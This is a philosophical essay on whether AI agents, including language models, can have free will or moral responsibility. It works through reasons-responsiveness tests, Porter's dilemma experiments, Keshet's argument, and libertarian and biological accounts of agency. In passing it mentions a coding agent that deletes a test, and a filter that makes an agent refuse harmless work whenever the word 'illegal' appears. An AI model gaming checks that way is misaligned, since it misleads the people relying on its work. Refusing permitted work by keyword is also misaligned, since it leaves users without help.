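Receptivity must follow an understandable pattern. If a tenant thinks a rent of £2,000 is a reason not to sign, but £3,000 is not, she doesn't understand what makes rent a reason. The agent must also be receptive to some moral reasons. Reactivity can be much weaker. It requires only one possible situation in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism leads it to do otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza argued that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. This weak requirement allows them to hold weak-willed people responsible, such as a man who knows he should stop drinking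 and regularly doesn't.

Al Mele objected that a man with agoraphobia might leave his house only if it were on fire. He would count as reactive, but he doesn't seem to control whether he goes out on an ordinary day. The objection is convincing, and it suggests that how often an agent reacts to good reasons matters as well as whether it ever could.

Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that responsibility requires. According to *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness*, guidance control also depends on the agent's owning the mechanism that produces the action, and they explain this ownership by the agent's history.

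### One decision under six variations

An experimenter can easily rerun a program with the same weights and settings and change one line of the input, but nobody can put a person back in the same situation with one fact changed.

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent authority to rent a flat for her. She has a dog, and she can pay up to £1,000 a month. The agent finds a flat for £900 that allows dogs, and a slightly worse one for £950. The sensible decision is to sign for the cheaper flat.

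The experimenter writes six more versions of the case. In three, she changes a reason. The rent of the cheaper flat doubles, its contract forbids dogs, or the landlord is illegally evicting a family to make room. In the other three, she changes only the wording. She lists the flats in reverse order, asks whether the agent should turn the flat down rather than sign, or gives the rent as £10,800 a year. Because sampling makes the agent's answers vary, she runs each version 100 times and counts how often it signs. The numbers below are invented to show what different kinds of system might do.

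| Version | Responsive to reasons | Unresponsive | Sensitive to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 96 | 90 |
| Rent doubled | 2 | 95 | 86 |
| Dogs forbidden | 5 | 97 | 92 |
| Illegal eviction | 14 | 96 | 88 |
| Flats in reverse order | 95 | 96 | 35 |
| "Should I turn it down?" | 97 | 95 | 20 |
| Rent given per year | 94 | 97 | 61 |

Two averages summarise each column. Let R be the average difference from the original when a reason changes, and W the average difference when only the wording changes. For the responsive system, R is 89 and W is about 1. For the unresponsive system, both are below 1. For the system that is sensitive to phrasing, R is about 3 and W is about 51. A system could also score high on both, which would mean that it reacts to wording as well as to reasons.

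These averages don't measure the direction of a change, so the experimenter should also check that the agent changes its decision in the way the reason supports. For example, halving the rent should not make the agent less likely to sign.

To separate receptivity from reactivity, she can also ask the agent in each version whether anything counts against signing. An agent that mentions the ban on dogs and then signs anyway has shown some receptivity, but it hasn't reacted to the reason. If it never mentions the ban, it may not have recognised the reason. The answers are only a rough guide, because an agent might take something into account without mentioning it.

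A simple script could pass much of this test with a rule that rejects any flat that is over budget or forbids dogs. The script would probably miss the eviction and anything else its author had not thought of, so the test is stronger if it includes reasons that nobody is likely to have prepared the system for.

A related problem is that a filter might stop the agent from signing whenever the word "illegal" appears. The refusal would then come from the filter, not from the mechanism that usually decides. A test for this would be to mention illegal parking in the description of the neighbourhood and see whether the agent refuses to sign.

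In 2025, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported one of these failures in language models. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. A model with it could advise someone against taking the flat and also against turning it down. Such a model may still respond to reasons, though not consistently. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

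### Porter's driverless car

In an earlier experiment, Porter (2024) reached a much more favourable verdict on language models. *Moral Agency in Silico* describes how Porter gave ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus a dilemma and changed it step by step. Porter set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero so that the models would behave deterministically.

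In the dilemma, a driverless car must either kill two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its one passenger. The models rated each outcome from −100 to +100 and then chose. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter told them that the passenger was their own mother, all four sacrificed the pedestrians instead. Porter then added pedestrians until each model changed its choice, and repeated the test after introducing friends who judged the model or pleaded with it.

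| Model | Pedestrians needed before the model sacrificed its mother | The same, with friends pleading |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions. All four identified inconsistencies, three disagreed with something they had decided, and two proposed revising their moral framework. Porter concludes that the models deliberate rationally, respond to reasons and have key features of compatibilist free will.

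Some of the results support responsiveness to reasons. The number of lives at stake is a relevant reason, and every model eventually put it first. Many people also think a person may give special weight to her own mother, but a language model has no mother, so the models were at best reasoning about a fiction.

The effect of the friends counts against Porter's conclusion. Their pleas may carry some moral weight, but hardly enough to justify 480 more deaths, the difference they made in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's case. According to Porter, the models judged on review that social pressure had influenced them too much. In terms of the six variations, this looks more like a high W than a high R.

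Porter's procedure also has no versions in which only the wording changes. Porter says the hypothesis would have been false if the models' decisions had stayed the same, but the experiment can't distinguish a system that responds to reasons from one that changes its decisions for bad reasons or none.

The ratings raise further doubts because they do not look like evaluations that guided the choices, even though the models usually chose the option with the higher number. When the passenger was its mother, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the deaths of the two pedestrians +20, which on Porter's scale makes them desirable. When the friends pleaded, o1-preview gave ratings of −175 and −150 on a scale that stops at −100. Porter goes furthest in describing the models as feeling psychological discomfort. But they had been asked to look for inconsistencies and reflect on any discomfort, so it is not surprising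 that they wrote about both.

### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks that no pattern of answers would be enough. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means acting in ways that express commitments one can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
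3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. So these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. When a woman thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

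The conclusion about responsibility follows without the third premise, which connects the argument to free will. Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will does not depend on indeterminism. He thinks it consists in responding to reasons and owning one's actions, so picking tokens at random adds nothing to it.

Most compatibilists could accept something like the first premise. Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, and only the deceiver has done something to answer for. He draws partly on an essay by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasts resentment and moral disapproval with an "objective attitude", in which we see someone only as a problem to manage, treat or control. A developer who retrains a coding agent after it deletes a test takes this attitude towards it. But Strawson also says that parents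 shift gradually between these attitudes as a child grows up. If he is right, the capacity to answer for one's actions can be partial, so it isn't enough to ask whether a system has it.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. Keshet supports it partly with two older arguments. John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them, and Stevan Harnad argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet grants that some models also process images or sound, but says text still dominates their output. On ownership, he says a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse or disown its outputs. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, and he thinks it cannot reconcile the two.

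That last claim is too strong. A model that sees both statements can point out the conflict and withdraw one of them, as three models in Porter's experiment did with their own decisions. Keshet can reply that the withdrawal is just more text, but he would then need to say what a system must do or contain for its withdrawal to count as real.

Functionalists answer that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a machine state that plays the role of a commitment is a commitment. Keshet replies that functional equivalence "at the level of input–output behavior" does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is true, but most functionalists define mental states by their relations to one another as well as to inputs and outputs. Two systems can give the same answers while only one contains a lasting state that stores a promise, rules out conflicting plans and leads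 to repairs after a failure.

Keshet further replies that even the right internal organisation would not be enough without intrinsic meaning and authorship. He and the functionalists disagree about what meaning is, and his reply assumes the point at issue. He also says that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so he can't rule it out in a machine just because the machine is physical. He needs to explain which physical systems have it and why.

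### Sampling during training

Keshet also claims that, during training, a language model always continues from text that people wrote and never from its own output: "Sampling is not used during training". From this he infers that a model's competence comes from recognising patterns and not from any grasp of meaning.

This is a fair description of how models first learn from text. It is wrong about the reinforcement learning that usually follows, and Keshet explicitly extends his argument to reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to that stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained in 2025 how it trained its reasoning model R1. The program gives the model a question and samples a group of answers. It scores each answer, for example by checking whether the solution to a mathematical problem is correct, and compares the score r with the group's average:

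advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model produces eight answers. Two are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58.

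This process requires sampling. If the program always took the most probable token, the eight answers would normally be identical and get the same score. None would be better than average, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

Keshet's premise about training therefore fails for these models, and so do some of the claims he builds on it. He says the training objective reflects regularities in language, not truth, but these models are rewarded for solutions that are correct or software that works when it is run. They also learn from their own attempts, which Keshet's description rules out.

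This doesn't make sampling a form of choice. In training, random variation produces different attempts, and a separate program scores them. A model could learn this way which answers earn rewards without recognising why they are good, much as Dennett's Skinnerian creatures repeat whatever worked. The process also doesn't show that the model owns what it does. The correction doesn't refute Keshet's objection about ownership, but the objection now has to rest on his account of meaning and commitment rather than on how these models learn.

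## Free will as undetermined choice

Keshet thinks random sampling adds nothing to a machine's freedom, and most compatibilists would agree. Libertarians don't think randomness is enough either, but they hold that nobody acts freely unless some choices could have gone differently given exactly the same past. Van Inwagen's consequence argument, from *An Essay on Free Will*, is the best-known defense of this view.

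### The consequence argument

The argument builds on the old worry about determinism. Nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so if these fix everything people do, it seems that nobody controls their own actions either.

Van Inwagen also stated the argument formally, in notation that Information Philosopher's *For Scholars* reproduces. P0 is the complete state of the world at some time in the distant past, L is the laws of nature, and P is any truth, such as that the woman signed the rental contract. "Nobody has a choice about p" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, a choice about whether p is true. The argument uses two rules. According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. According to Beta, if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q.

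1. Necessarily, if P0 and L are true, P is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if P0 is true, then if L is true, P is true. (This rewords line 1.)
3. So nobody has a choice about the fact that if P0 is true, then if L is true, P is true. (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. Nobody has a choice about P0.
5. So nobody has a choice about the fact that if L is true, P is true. (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
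6. Nobody has a choice about L.
7. So nobody has a choice about P. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

P can be any truth, so if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything. The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot's trip by ferry.

Some critics reject Beta. The philosopher Matija Bajić discusses a counterexample by David Johnson and Thomas McKay. Suppose a coin lies in a drawer and nobody tosses it. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have ensured that it landed heads, and the same goes for tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But people did have a choice about that, because anyone could have taken the coin out and tossed it, and it would then have landed one way or the other.

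Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample in 2000 and tightened his definition. Roughly, nobody has a choice about p only if p would still have been true whichever available action anyone had taken. The coin example no longer works as a counterexample, because a toss might have produced heads. *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) argues that the new version is logically valid, unlike the original.

The argument is valid, but compatibilists can question whether lines 4 and 6 are true. In McCarthy's sense of "can", the robot can take the tunnel, because it would have done so if its program had output "tunnel". If determinism is true, the past or the laws would have been slightly different in that case. The philosopher David Lewis accepted a consequence of this kind in 1981. He held that he could have raised his hand when he didn't, and that if he had, some actual law would have been false, although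 raising his hand would not have caused the law to be broken.

Incompatibilists find such an ability incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* explains that they tend to think we can do otherwise only if doing otherwise is a possible continuation of the actual past under the actual laws. Someone who already understands "can" this way will find the argument very strong. A compatibilist who understands it as McCarthy did has little reason to change her mind, and List would add that the argument does not rule out openness at the level of agency. The argument forces compatibilists to say something odd about the past or the laws, but it does not refute them.

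### Turing's random element

If the argument succeeds, a computer that runs deterministically cannot choose freely. Alan Turing discussed this problem in a 1951 BBC radio talk. He said that a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined, but a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. He suggested that one solution would be to make its behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this isn't really necessary, because it is easy to build a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He left open whether our own feeling of free will is an illusion.

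Pseudo-random number generators confirm Turing's point that a determined process can look random. A simple one might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. The sequence looks haphazard, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can work it out in advance. By contrast, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in a radium atom's state fixes when it will decay.

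This difference matters in practice. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, point out that pseudo-random generators are not secure enough for some kinds of encryption, and that some online casinos advertise their use of quantum randomness. They also cite the casinos against the view that quantum events never matter at the scale of everyday life, since a single photon can affect which cards a player gets, and so how much money she has afterwards.

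Connecting a language model to a piece of radium, so that radioactive decay helped select its tokens, would make no important difference to a compatibilist. It would remove one obstacle for a libertarian, since the model's next token would no longer follow from the past and the laws of nature. But nobody thinks that connecting a fruit machine to the same radium would give it free will. Libertarians therefore have to explain where in an agent the indeterminism must occur and what the agent contributes.

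### Competing efforts

The American philosopher Robert Kane gave one of the most detailed answers in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). His example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to help but also wants to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that two processes run in her brain at once, each an effort to make one of the choices, and that they interfere with each other. The conflict amplifies tiny undetermined events among her neurons, so nothing determines beforehand which effort will succeed. Whichever one does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had.

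Kane calls these choices self-forming actions because they help make people who they are. They may be rare. Once a person has formed her character through them, her later actions can be free even if her character determines them, as Kane would say of Luther's stand against the Church. His underlying requirement is "ultimate responsibility", that people must be the ultimate sources of at least some of their choices.

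To meet Kane's conditions, a machine would have to have two conflicting goals, pursue both at once through processes that interfere with each other, and contain physical noise that can change which goal prevails. The outcome would also have to affect what the machine later wants. The delivery robot does nothing like this, because it calculates one number for each route and takes the route with the lowest. An engineer could build two controllers that compete for the same wheels and add a radioactive source to supply the noise, but it would be much harder to show that either controller was making an effort rather than merely running.

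### Chance first, judgement second

Two-stage models put the indeterminism before the agent decides. Chance affects which possibilities come to mind, and the agent then uses judgement to choose among them. In an 1884 lecture, William James defended a role for chance, saying that it was still open which of two streets he would take home.

Although Dennett was a compatibilist, he set out a model of libertarian free will in his 1978 essay "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want". In this model, a partly undetermined process produces considerations, and the agent rejects some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest to a decision. Al Mele similarly proposed in the 1990s that it may be undetermined which of an agent's beliefs occur to her while she deliberates, but that once they have, her judgement about what is best can determine what she does.

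If chance affects which considerations come to mind, rather than the final choice, a person never finds herself doing something she judged to be worse. The drawback is that once the considerations have come to mind, only one decision can follow. If a tenant happens not to think of asking for a lower rent, she will sign at the full price, and she had no control over whether she thought of it.

A machine that works like this is easy to build. A language model could draft five replies to a landlord, using a physical source of randomness for the sampling, and a deterministic program could score the drafts and send the best. If this arrangement supplies all the indeterminism that free will needs, an engineer can supply it by replacing one small component. A libertarian could accept that and say the machine still lacks something, such as real judgement. But free will would then depend mostly on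 judgement, which compatibilists already require.

### The agent as a cause

Other libertarians think that no arrangement of events is enough for free will. Suppose Joe throws a rock and breaks a window. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of agent causation say that the throw caused the window to break, Joe's choice caused the throw, and Joe himself, not any earlier event, caused the choice. They add that since Joe is a person and not an event, he is not the kind of thing that something else could cause.

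Timothy O'Connor developed this view in *Persons and Causes* (2000). He thinks that the power to cause one's own choices emerges when matter is organised in the right way, but is something more than what the parts do. In his view, reasons make some choices more likely without producing them. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), applies a related idea to many animals as well as people. She holds that an animal settles what its body will do at the time it acts, and that it could not do this if the past had already settled the matter.

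Many philosophers find agent causation incoherent because they can't make sense of a person causing something except through a change or state in her. Others think it is possible but would be just as possible in a deterministic world, which would remove libertarians' reason for invoking it.

On O'Connor's view, neither better software nor randomness from radium would be enough to make a computer free. The computer as a whole would need a power that its components don't jointly have, and engineers seem able to explain everything a computer does by its components and their arrangement. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell ties a comparable power to being alive. But O'Connor's kind of power is hard to detect even in people, so an observer could not rule it out in a machine just by watching it.

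### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen believes in free will and thinks it is incompatible with determinism, but he also finds undetermined choices deeply puzzling. In a 2000 paper, he imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and that God then returns the universe to its state just before her choice and lets it run again. In the passage Peped quotes in *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*, God does this about a thousand times, and Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would become convinced that the result of the next replay was a matter of chance.

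Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame spell out the rest of the argument. If Alice's choice on replay 5,087 is random, her original choice was random too, because it didn't depend on whether God would later arrange any replays. Her original choice was therefore not free. Philosophers call this kind of argument the luck objection. James had imagined a replay of his own walk home, by one street the first time and the other the second, and saw nothing wrong with it.

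A language model gives the argument exact numbers. Suppose an agent is about to answer a landlord, and the model gives "accept" a score of 2 and "decline" a score of 1. The program turns scores into probabilities with the formula

P(accept) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probability of accepting is about 0.73, and a thousand replays would give about 730 acceptances and 270 refusals. At T = 0.5 it is about 0.88, which would give about 880 and 120.

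Whether exact replays can differ depends on how the program generates its random numbers. To pick a token at T = 1, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below 0.73. If an engineer restores everything, including the state of a pseudo-random generator, the program will draw the same number every time, say 0.41, and all thousand replies will accept. She gets the split of 730 to 270 only if she changes the generator's starting value, and then she has not replayed exactly the same situation. If the numbers came from radium decay, exact replays could differ, though no engineer could carry them out. So the consequence argument applies to an ordinary language model, and the luck objection applies to one with a physical source of randomness.

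The model had some control over the odds of each replay. Its calculation gave "accept" the higher score, and if the rent had been twice as high, the scores might have been the other way round. But once it had calculated the scores, the difference between one of the 730 replays and one of the 270 came from the draw, not from anything in the model. A lower temperature makes the reply depend more on the scores, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program always accepts. The scores then fully determine the reply, which removes the openness that libertarians want.

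Kane replied to the luck objection by pointing out that people can be responsible for results they could not guarantee. In one of his examples, a man angrily brings his arm down on a glass table, and it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance did it, because he was trying to break it. Similarly, the businesswoman is trying to make both choices, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

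This is a good reply to the claim that chance always removes responsibility, but it does little to support the case for free will in the language model. Kane puts the noise inside the efforts, whereas the model produces both scores in a single calculation and the draw happens afterwards. A long chain of thought comes a little closer to Kane's account, because each draw affects what the model considers next. For example, an early token that leads it to mention the dog may result in a refusal. But the chain need not contain anything that corresponds to two efforts struggling against each other.

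The reply also leaves it hard to see how it was up to the businesswoman, who was trying to do both things, which attempt succeeded. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would count as free. If the woman had used a Geiger counter to choose between her two wishes, Kane could say that the result didn't come from her own effort. That is a real difference, but it isn't obvious that making the effort gives her more control over the result.

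Kane thinks a person's reasons are among the causes of her choice, which raises a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those reasons presumably have earlier causes too, so she still isn't the ultimate source of what she does. Agent causation is supposed to solve this problem, but van Inwagen and Mele have both argued that it would not give the agent control over an undetermined event. Even if Alice herself causes each choice, the replays will still come out roughly half and half.

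Pruss (2022) thinks the replay argument fails for a different reason. The replays might settle into a stable mixture of outcomes, as Alice's do, but they might all come out the same or never settle. Pruss argues that identical results would count against the agent's control, and that results with no stable pattern would count against it or be neutral. Since not every possible result can be evidence against the same hypothesis, a stable mixture must be neutral or count in favour of control. The reasoning about evidence is correct, but compatibilists will reject the claim about identical results. If a host refuses to poison a guest in all thousand replays, she seems to be fully in control. Van Inwagen could also reply that he meant the replays only as a way to picture an undetermined choice, not as evidence.

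### Projective simulation

Hans Briegel, a physicist at the University of Innsbruck, and Thomas Müller, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, tried to answer the luck objection with a working model. They want to show that an undetermined event can be something an agent did, just as pushing a book off a table can be something a cat did. They call this attributable agency, which is a more modest target than free will but one they think free will requires.

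The model, projective simulation, is a learning program whose memory consists of "clips", short fragments of experience such as something it perceived or did. When the program perceives something, a clip becomes active and activates another at random, with probabilities that depend on what the program has learned. This continues until a clip triggers an action. If the action brings a reward, every step that led to it becomes more likely. The program can also vary and combine clips, so it sometimes runs through episodes that never happened. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) presented projective simulation as a way to reconcile freedom with the laws of physics, and mentioned two-stage models as an earlier attempt.

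In the simplest test, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the arrow means nothing to the program. Each of its two moves has a weight of 1, and the probability of a move is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, so each has a probability of 1/2. Whenever a move succeeds, its weight for that arrow goes up by 1:

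| Rewards for the correct move | Weights | Probability of the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 and 1 | 0.80 |

The designers can add forgetting, which pulls every weight back towards 1 by a fixed fraction at each step. If the fraction is a tenth, the correct move's weight cannot rise above 11, so its probability stays below about 0.92. The program can also pause before it acts. If its memory records that the move it has picked failed last time, it picks again. If each pick is right with a probability of 0.8, one extra pick raises the probability of getting the right move to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, provided the program's memory of which move worked is correct.

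A later paper, *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018), illustrates the random steps with a cat that may jump onto a desk. She first remembers how warm the desk is in the sun, which makes her jump with probability 1/2. If she doesn't jump, she remembers that her owner pays attention to her when she disturbs his typing, which again makes her jump with probability 1/2. If she still doesn't jump, she remembers him brushing her off the desk, and then either walks away or starts again, with equal probability. In each round she therefore jumps with probability 3/4, walks away with probability 1/8 and starts again with probability 1/8. Overall, she is six times as likely to jump as to walk away, so she jumps in 6/7 of all cases.

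Briegel and Müller give three reasons why replays wouldn't show that the cat's behaviour is only chance. First, a bare probability of 6/7 leaves out the agent. The cat goes through a series of memories rather than working out that figure and tossing a coin, and if she walks away, the memory of her owner brushing her off explains why. Second, the probabilities come from her own past, so her behaviour makes sense even though it isn't fixed. Third, it isn't clear what a replay would be, because an agent constantly interacts with its surroundings, and in some replay a cosmic ray might hit it.

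The last of these reasons is weak, since van Inwagen's God restores the entire universe. The point about memories is better, but dividing one random event into several smaller ones does not in itself give the cat more control. Müller and Briegel accept that nothing explains why she walked away rather than jumped. They reply that everyday explanations don't usually have to meet that standard, and they seem right. If a friend says she took the bus because it was raining, we accept the explanation, even if we think she might have walked in the same rain.

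The model makes a reasonable case that an undetermined action can belong to an agent, but it gives libertarians less support than it may appear to. Briegel and Müller admit that the program would behave much the same in most situations with a pseudo-random generator, so it doesn't show that agency needs indeterminism. The 2018 paper explicitly disclaims that aim and leaves free will and moral responsibility aside. The example of a cat on a desk doesn't help with Alice's problem, which was whether we can praise her for telling the truth.

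### Learning and agency

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (2016), the philosopher Tim Räz uses the same program to argue that an agent must have control over what it does, and that it can only get control by learning. His argument doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic.

Räz compares the learning program with two others that play the same blocking game. One has the correct moves built in and the other always moves at random. He doesn't count either as an agent, since the designers decided everything the first one does, and the second is a random generator. The learning program doesn't qualify in its first few rounds either, because its moves depend only on the designers' settings and on chance. After some training, its probabilities reflect what has worked for it, and Räz is willing to call its moves very rudimentary actions.

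The difference appears if the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. The built-in program goes from blocking every attack to blocking none. The random one still blocks half. One version of the learning program falls from blocking over 90% of attacks to under 10%, but then learns the new meaning and recovers.

An engineer could write a program that switches to the other move whenever the last one failed, and it would handle the reversal well. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because the engineer anticipated every situation and specified the response. In his view, an agent must be able to change how it responds through its interactions with its surroundings, and it is not enough for its behaviour to depend on its past.

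This probably counts in favour of language-model agents, since nobody wrote down their responses in advance. It is less clear what Räz should say about a model whose weights no longer change after release. Copying raises another difficulty. If an engineer copies a trained program onto a new robot, the new robot will behave exactly as the old one would, though it has never learned anything. Räz could say the copy inherits the old robot's history. Otherwise he would have to say that one of two identical robots is an agent and the other isn't.

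### Copies and quantum states

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that whether someone could copy a machine bears directly on whether it could be free. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he asked whether anyone could, even in principle, scan a person and predict her choices without destroying her. The owner of a digital program can clearly do the equivalent by backing it up and running the copy first to see what it does.

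The answer may be different for a brain, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson speculated that brains might amplify unmeasured quantum states from the early universe. If so, an observer might be unable to predict even the probabilities of what a person will do. Radium would not give a machine this kind of freedom, because physicists know the probabilities of its decay very precisely. Aaronson therefore requires more than Turing's random element. He offered this as a possibility for science to investigate, and didn't claim to have shown that people have free will.

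He also considered the objection that one could connect a computer to something unpredictable, such as a gerbil in a box. He answered that the gerbil would be a detachable extra, and that the program could think just as well without it. He suggested that in a brain, the source of unpredictability might not be so cleanly separable from the thinking.

Even if Aaronson is right about brains, it isn't obvious why copying should matter so much. If someone secretly made a perfect copy of the woman who signed the rental contract, her signature would not seem any less her own. Most people would be troubled instead by the thought that someone used the copy to predict or manipulate her. But prediction alone does not take away control, since her friends may have known all along that she would sign.

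The impossibility of copying also creates a problem for explaining agency by quantum physics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, strictly define an agent as something that can build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. An agent has to copy information from its surroundings to build the model. It also has to copy the model to compare actions, such as walking and taking the bus, so that it can try out one action on each copy.

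A purely quantum system can't do this in general, because quantum processes are linear. Suppose a device copies the state 0 by turning it into 00, and copies 1 by turning it into 11. Because the device is linear, it will turn a mixture of the two, a·0 + b·1, into a·00 + b·11. This is not a true copy, which would be (a·0 + b·1)(a·0 + b·1) and would also contain the combinations 01 and 10. Imperfect copying is possible, but Adlam and colleagues conclude that it would not be accurate or general enough. They also show that the system would fail even with an unlimited supply of ready-made copies, because no linear process can compare the simulated results and reliably carry out the best action.

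They conclude that agency needs a good deal of classical machinery, meaning parts whose states can be copied, and that anyone proposing a quantum theory of free will must explain what role that machinery plays and why it doesn't make the quantum part redundant. The result doesn't rule out Aaronson's proposal, in which quantum states would influence a mostly classical brain. It also doesn't affect projective simulation on an ordinary computer, or a language model with a radium source, since both store their memories classically and use chance only to select the next step.

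## The view that agency needs a living or conscious subject

Some biologists and philosophers hold that a system may predict, compare and select without being an agent, because an agent has to be alive or, on other accounts, conscious. On these views, a radium source would not remove the real obstacle to the delivery robot's being an agent, because it would not give the robot anything to lose, and few people would expect it to make the robot feel anything. Life and consciousness are separate requirements, since a bacterium is alive but hardly anyone thinks it deliberates or feels much.

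### How an organism makes its own makers

Rosen, who defined anticipatory systems, argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that living things differ from machines in how their parts come into being. Mossio, Longo and Stewart explain and then criticise this argument in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009).

Suppose a process f turns an input a into an output b, so that b = f(a). We can answer "why b?" with "because of a", which Rosen called the material cause, or "because of f", which he called the efficient cause. For a loaf of bread, flour is the material cause and the baker is the efficient cause. In physics, f is a law of nature, and "why f?" has no further answer. Rosen thought that in biology it does, and that the answer lies inside the organism.

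A cell takes in food and energy, A. Its enzymes, together with the membrane that keeps the ingredients from drifting away, turn these into a network of chemical reactions, B. Enzymes do not last, so something must keep producing them. Rosen called this repair, Φ. But something must produce Φ as well, and if that were a fourth thing, it would need a producer of its own, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by giving the job to B, which the cell already makes:

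| Product | Material | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| B, the network of reactions | A, food and energy | f, the enzymes and membrane |
| f, the enzymes and membrane | B | Φ, repair |
| Φ, repair | f | B |

In symbols, B = f(A), f = Φ(B) and Φ = B(f). Every producer in the last column is also a product in the first, and only the food comes from outside. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation" and considered it the defining property of life.

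The delivery robot is not like this, because factories made its wheels and chips and an engineer wrote its program. A 3D printer on board would let it replace a broken wheel, but it would still need something else to replace the printer when that broke.

Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, say it is uncontroversial that an organism must generate its own catalysts. Rosen's controversial inference from this was that an organism is not a mechanism and that no computer can simulate it. He reasoned that in a system with a computable model, each job belongs to a physically separate state. In the cell, B is a product in one row of the table and a producer in another, so the model would have to split B in two. Each half would then need a producer, which would also have to be split. This splitting would never end, so no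 program could complete it.

### Three programs in a ring

Mossio and colleagues replied by writing the mathematical core of a program. They used the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which any function can take any function, including itself, as input. It can express everything a computer can compute. The same expression can be a product in one place and a producer in another, so the two roles don't have to be split.

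Substituting the equations for B and Φ into the one for f leaves only f and the food:

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

If G(x) stands for ((x(A))(x))(x(A)), the equation becomes f = G(f). The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, which turns any G into an expression YG such that G(YG) = YG. So f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. The circularity is harmless. Programmers often define functions in terms of themselves, such as by defining the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3.

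Unlike the factorial, this computation never finishes, because writing out f gives an expression that begins with f again. Mossio and colleagues suggest that this may explain the disagreement, since Rosen called something computable only if its computation halts. They think his definition is too narrow, and a general theory of computation does have to include programs that run forever. Halting is also an odd requirement for a model of life, since a cell's metabolism has to keep running for the cell to stay alive.

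The solution has almost no biological content. Mossio and colleagues describe it as proof that a solution exists, and they propose that someone write three programs, each of which writes the next, that adequately represent metabolism, repair and replication. They would relax Rosen's equations to make this plausible. For instance, the third equation treats enzymes as the raw material for replication, whereas real cells use enzymes to build nucleic acids but don't make nucleic acids out of them.

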